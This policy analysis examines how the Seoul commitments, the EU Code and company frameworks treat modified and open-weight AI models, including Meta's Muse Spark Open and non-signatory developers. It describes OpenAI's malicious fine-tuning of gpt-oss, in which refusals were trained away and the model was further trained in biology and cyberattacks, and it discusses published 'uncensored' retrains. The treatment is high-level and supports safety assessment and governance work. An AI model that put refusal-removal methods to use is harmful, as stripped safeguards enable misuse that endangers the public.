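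METR's template lets a company skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and conditions of use haven't changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. The six-month rule covers only each company's most capable models, so a less capable model can go longer without a full assessment unless something undermines the original reasoning.

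In the hypothetical series of updates, the Code would normally require an updated report by the sixth month if the model was among the company's most capable, however small each step was. METR's template suggests checking much sooner, during development, with light and possibly automated tests at every doubling of effective compute. The second update would cross that threshold with its 2.25-fold gain. These tests take few enough resources to run often, and the company can use the results to decide when it needs more intensive ones.

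The rules differ if one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifying company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes used more than a third as much computation as the original. Microsoft's fine-tuning trigger uses the same fraction. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computation went into another company's model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

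The Seoul commitments set no computation threshold for when a modified model needs a new assessment. They apply to signatories' own "frontier AI models and systems", and a product that a signatory builds on another company's model is the signatory's own system. If that product matches the most advanced models, the signatory has to assess it before release, even if its fine-tuning took only a hundredth of the original computation. The signatory can draw on the original developer's tests, but those tests will not cover what it has added.

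## Are open-weight models covered?

The Seoul commitments cover open-weight models on the same terms as any other. Their footnote defines frontier AI by comparing models' capabilities, with no exception for models that anyone can download, retrain and run. If an open-weight model matches the most advanced models, the signatory that publishes it has to assess the model's risks, compare them with the signatory's own thresholds and report the model's limitations. A signatory could still argue for leaving an open-weight model out because it trails the best closed models by some months or because equally capable weights are already public.

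### What the text contains on weights

AGORA's copy of the commitments mentions weights only in the two promises to secure them before release. Neither promise applies after publication, when securing the weights would be pointless because anyone can download them. The drafters evidently knew that some signatories release weights, and securing weights is the only duty they limited for that reason. The duties to assess a model, set thresholds and report publicly have no such limit.

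The security duty still matters before an open release, because the company may decide not to publish the weights once it has finished its assessment. If someone steals them first, the company can no longer withhold them.

The EU's AI Act does exempt developers of open-source models from some paperwork. But the exemption doesn't cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. For the strongest models, European law therefore reaches the same result as the Seoul text.

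### Why publication changes the assessment

Under paragraph I, an assessment should consider how well safeguards reduce the risks of a model's "foreseeable use and misuse". With open weights, foreseeable misuse includes retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated the danger by measuring how often the published version refused unsafe requests, but an attacker would use a modified version.

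OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists three kinds of argument that malicious users could not do severe harm with a dangerous model: the model refuses to help and resists attempts to trick it, monitoring catches the people who get past the refusals, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out the last two, because the developer no longer knows who is running the model or what they ask it. The refusals last only until someone removes them with further training. Google DeepMind gave the same reason for guarding weights in the first version of its framework, in May 2024. The only good argument left to a company that publishes weights is that the model couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards.

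The promise in paragraph IV not to deploy models that are too risky is stricter for open models than for closed ones. A closed model capable of helping a novice make a weapon might stay below the threshold because of filters and monitoring. The same model would exceed it if its weights were public.

Paragraph V, under which companies keep checking their safeguards and add more if necessary, is hard to carry out for open-weight models. The developer can keep testing its own copy and warn the public about what it finds, but it can't see how other people use their copies, or repair or recall them. Meta (2025) acknowledged part of this problem in its first safety framework, which listed better monitoring of open-source models after release as a subject for future research.

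### "It is some months behind"

The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open models, now holds back its strongest model too. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

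The text best supports reading the footnote as comparing a model's overall ability with the best in the industry. On that reading, a model that is clearly behind isn't frontier AI, whether or not its weights are open. The argument that open models aren't covered because they lag is therefore good when the gap is large. But a lag of a few months may amount to only a few points on a benchmark, and "match" probably includes models that fall slightly short. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, with its 12-month limit, would include most open models that are four or six months behind.

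Some company frameworks support the argument from lag. For example, G42 presumes that weaker models are safe, and Google concentrates on models close to its own best. Google's open-weight Gemma models are generally much smaller than its Gemini models, so they would normally get only the optional screening. Meta's first framework was the most favourable to the argument, but it was inconsistent. Its opening section repeated the Seoul phrase "match or exceed", while its glossary defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" the most advanced ones, which would have excluded a model that only matched them.

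The weakness of this argument is that a model's rank is a poor guide to its danger once its weights are public. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" risk in biology, the level at which the company requires strong safeguards. Suppose an open model reached the same level six months later, when closed models had moved further ahead. It would be behind the frontier but more dangerous than ChatGPT Agent was, because nobody could filter or monitor its use. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace.

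Two signatories now have frameworks that can cover models that trail the most advanced ones. OpenAI's thresholds are fixed, so a model can reach them however many better models exist. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, a new model is frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, if it is likely to equal a model that Meta has already found capable of contributing substantially to a catastrophe, or if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations. A model that trails the leaders by a year could qualify under the second test.

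### "Equally capable weights are already public"

The other argument is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if attackers can already download one that is just as good, while publishing it may help researchers, small companies and defenders. This is a sensible point about consequences, and several documents support it.

The Seoul promise to protect unreleased weights has no exception for models that are less capable than public ones. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, exempts a company from securing a model if at least one model with public weights is more capable. A model that only equals the best public one doesn't qualify. The exemption covers only the Code's security commitment, so the company still has to assess the model's risks.

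OpenAI's framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must confirm that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition would be hard to meet if OpenAI released an open-weight model in response to another developer's, since attackers can strip the safeguards from both.

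Meta's first framework left more room to argue that a rival's open release lowers a model's risk level. A model reached the highest level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which no model can do once a rival has published equally good weights. In the 2026 version, the main standard is whether a model "could substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta also now compares the outcomes it tracks with what people could do using existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a rival's open model no longer makes an outcome count as already achievable.

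The existence of an equally capable model is no reason to exclude a model, because the footnote covers models that "match" the most advanced ones. Signatories may take into account what is already public when they assess a model, but they still have to assess it.

Relying on comparisons alone is also risky. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and put considerable weight on marginal risk, warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to dangerous levels "even without any clear step change". They retrained gpt-oss, OpenAI's own open model, to be as dangerous as possible. The retrained version scored about three to five points higher than a leading Chinese open model on a set of outside biology tests. Five successive releases with leads of that size would raise the best public score by 15 to 25 points, although each publisher could truthfully call its own contribution small.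 They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight language models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers tried to make a near-final version of the larger model as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology and cyberattacks, and gave it tools such as a web browser.

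The test was meant to imitate an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its "High" level, and with open models from three Chinese developers.

In biology the retraining helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but on average it did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. In cybersecurity the retraining made little difference, and the model stayed behind o3. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up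 too early. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The comparison with the other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't retrain those models in the same way. On the other hand, the researchers acknowledge that their training data were limited and that a determined attacker might find better methods. They also tested leaving dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that survives downloading. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without that cut.

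OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the retraining, which took so many resources. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent in its view, and OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them.

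That omission matters because the Seoul text calls for thresholds that can be assessed for breaches. OpenAI has published a verbal description of the "High" level. Readers can see that the retrained gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but they cannot tell how close either model came to the scores that would have stopped the release.

METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR states that its conclusions did not change. METR could recommend only steps that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and it did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

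The Seoul text may not have required any of this, since gpt-oss trailed o3 and so was probably not frontier AI on the overall reading. OpenAI's own framework is clearer. It gives "releasing weights" as an example of a change that can make earlier assessments inapplicable, and it calls for fine-tuning during tests "if the weights will be released". But under a footnote, OpenAI ordinarily adds no safety measures for a model it distils or fine-tunes from one that was below "High", unless it has reason to believe that the model's abilities have risen significantly.

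### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025, two months after it published its first framework. The accompanying model card covered severe risks briefly. It described the kinds of test Meta had used for chemical and biological weapons but gave no results, and it stated in one sentence that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It gave outsiders very little to check compared with OpenAI's work on gpt-oss four months later.

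Under Meta's glossary, Llama 4 would have counted as frontier AI only if it beat the most advanced models, which by then included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's framework also didn't promise a detailed report for each release, only a plan to keep sharing information through documents such as model cards. The Seoul commitments probably didn't cover Llama 4 either if a model has to be compared with the best from any company. If a company has to compare a model with its own best, they did cover Llama 4, and a model card without results would then be a thin report on a model that Meta could never recall.

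The 2026 framework is much more specific about open models. Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each "closed or open" frontier release, with evaluation results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. The report is due "in a timely manner", which is no firmer than the Seoul text. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it will first train the model in the dangerous fields to estimate how capable it could become in them, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. When it tests its safeguards, it will assume that attackers can retrain the model.

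Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's new framework as more rigorous than the old one, but the new framework is looser in one respect. The old instruction for a model at the "High" level was "Do not release", whereas Meta may now deploy such a model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. This loosens the rule for closed models but may change little for open-weight ones, because Meta would need safeguards that hold up against retraining, and OpenAI found that refusals don't.

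Under the framework, Meta will also promptly update a preparedness report if circumstances change its risk assessment, for example when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. Muse Spark is a likely case. Meta launched it as a closed model, and in its April report Meta (2026) concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI, the company's assistant.

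On 15 October Meta published weights under the same family name. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model runs on a high-end Apple desktop. Safeguards that Meta operates on its own servers can't protect a copy running on someone else's computer, so the April conclusion doesn't apply to this release. Meta's own rule calls for an updated report if Muse Spark Open is an open-weight version of the earlier model, as its name suggests, or a new report if it is a separate model that meets Meta's definition of frontier AI.

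### Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral and Nvidia

For several other signatories, open weights are a large part of the business. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and of GLM-5 in February 2026. MiniMax published the weights of M2 in October 2025. Mistral published those of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, the same month Nvidia began releasing its Nemotron 3 family.

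In December 2025, METR listed Zhipu, MiniMax and Mistral among the six signatories without a safety framework. They had not told the public which severe risks they would test for or what result would stop them from publishing a model, though they could have run such tests privately. Zhipu's technical report on GLM-4.5 includes a safety evaluation, but it consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as offensive language, ethics, privacy and health. These questions don't test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, with its refusals intact or removed.

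Mistral's position is slightly different because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. If one of its models is in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, Mistral must give the EU's AI Office a full risk report, though the public might see only a summary or nothing.

Nvidia has a framework, but METR found that it has no capability thresholds. Even a full assessment under it would therefore not show how far a model was from a level at which Nvidia would withhold the weights. Nvidia's cards for Nemotron models come with short supplements on bias, explainability, safety and privacy, which are useful to developers building on the models but are not assessments of severe risk.

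Whether the commitments cover these models depends on how one reads the footnote. If the comparison is with the best models from any company, the developers could argue that they owed no assessment, because their models trailed the best closed models at release. If the comparison is with the developer's own best model, a flagship like GLM-5 or Mistral Large 3 is plainly in scope. The missing frameworks breach the commitments on any reading.

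### Developers and modifiers outside the commitments

The Seoul commitments apply only to the companies that signed them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading publishers of open weights, are not among the original sixteen signatories or the four later ones that MLex named in February 2025. As of June 2026, the UK government's page had not changed since those four joined. Both companies can therefore publish a model that matches the best in the world without having any obligations under the commitments.

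The three open models that OpenAI used as its baseline for gpt-oss came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, none of which has signed the commitments. This weakens the argument that a release is acceptable because equally capable weights are already public. A signatory that relies on that argument lets companies outside the commitments decide how much risk is acceptable.

The commitments also don't cover most firms that modify open models. Wallace and colleagues cite a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained and published as "uncensored". Perplexity wanted to remove political censorship, which has little to do with the severe risks in the Seoul text. But neither DeepSeek nor Perplexity is a signatory, so the commitments would not have applied even if the retraining had made the model better at designing pathogens.

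A signatory that published the original model has some responsibility for what others do with it. Paragraph I covers foreseeable misuse, and retraining by outsiders is foreseeable, so the signatory should take it into account before publishing. How far ahead it has to look is less clear. METR notes that OpenAI's test of gpt-oss left out a biology start-up that does major retraining for honest reasons and then publishes the improved weights, which less capable people could adapt further. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a limited budget, and a well-funded start-up might do more. A signatory can't test every possibility, but one that expects scientific customers to retrain its model should at least estimate what the retrained model could do.

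Other companies use open models in their products without publishing a modified version. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company used Alibaba's Qwen models, but Airbnb has not signed the Seoul commitments. Most such products do narrow jobs like answering customers or writing code, so few would count as frontier AI and be covered even if their makers had signed.

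Some signatories sell access to open models from companies that haven't signed the commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, both offer DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers. Hosting another company's model for customers, unlike building a product on it, probably doesn't make the model a signatory's own, so neither company would have to assess R1.
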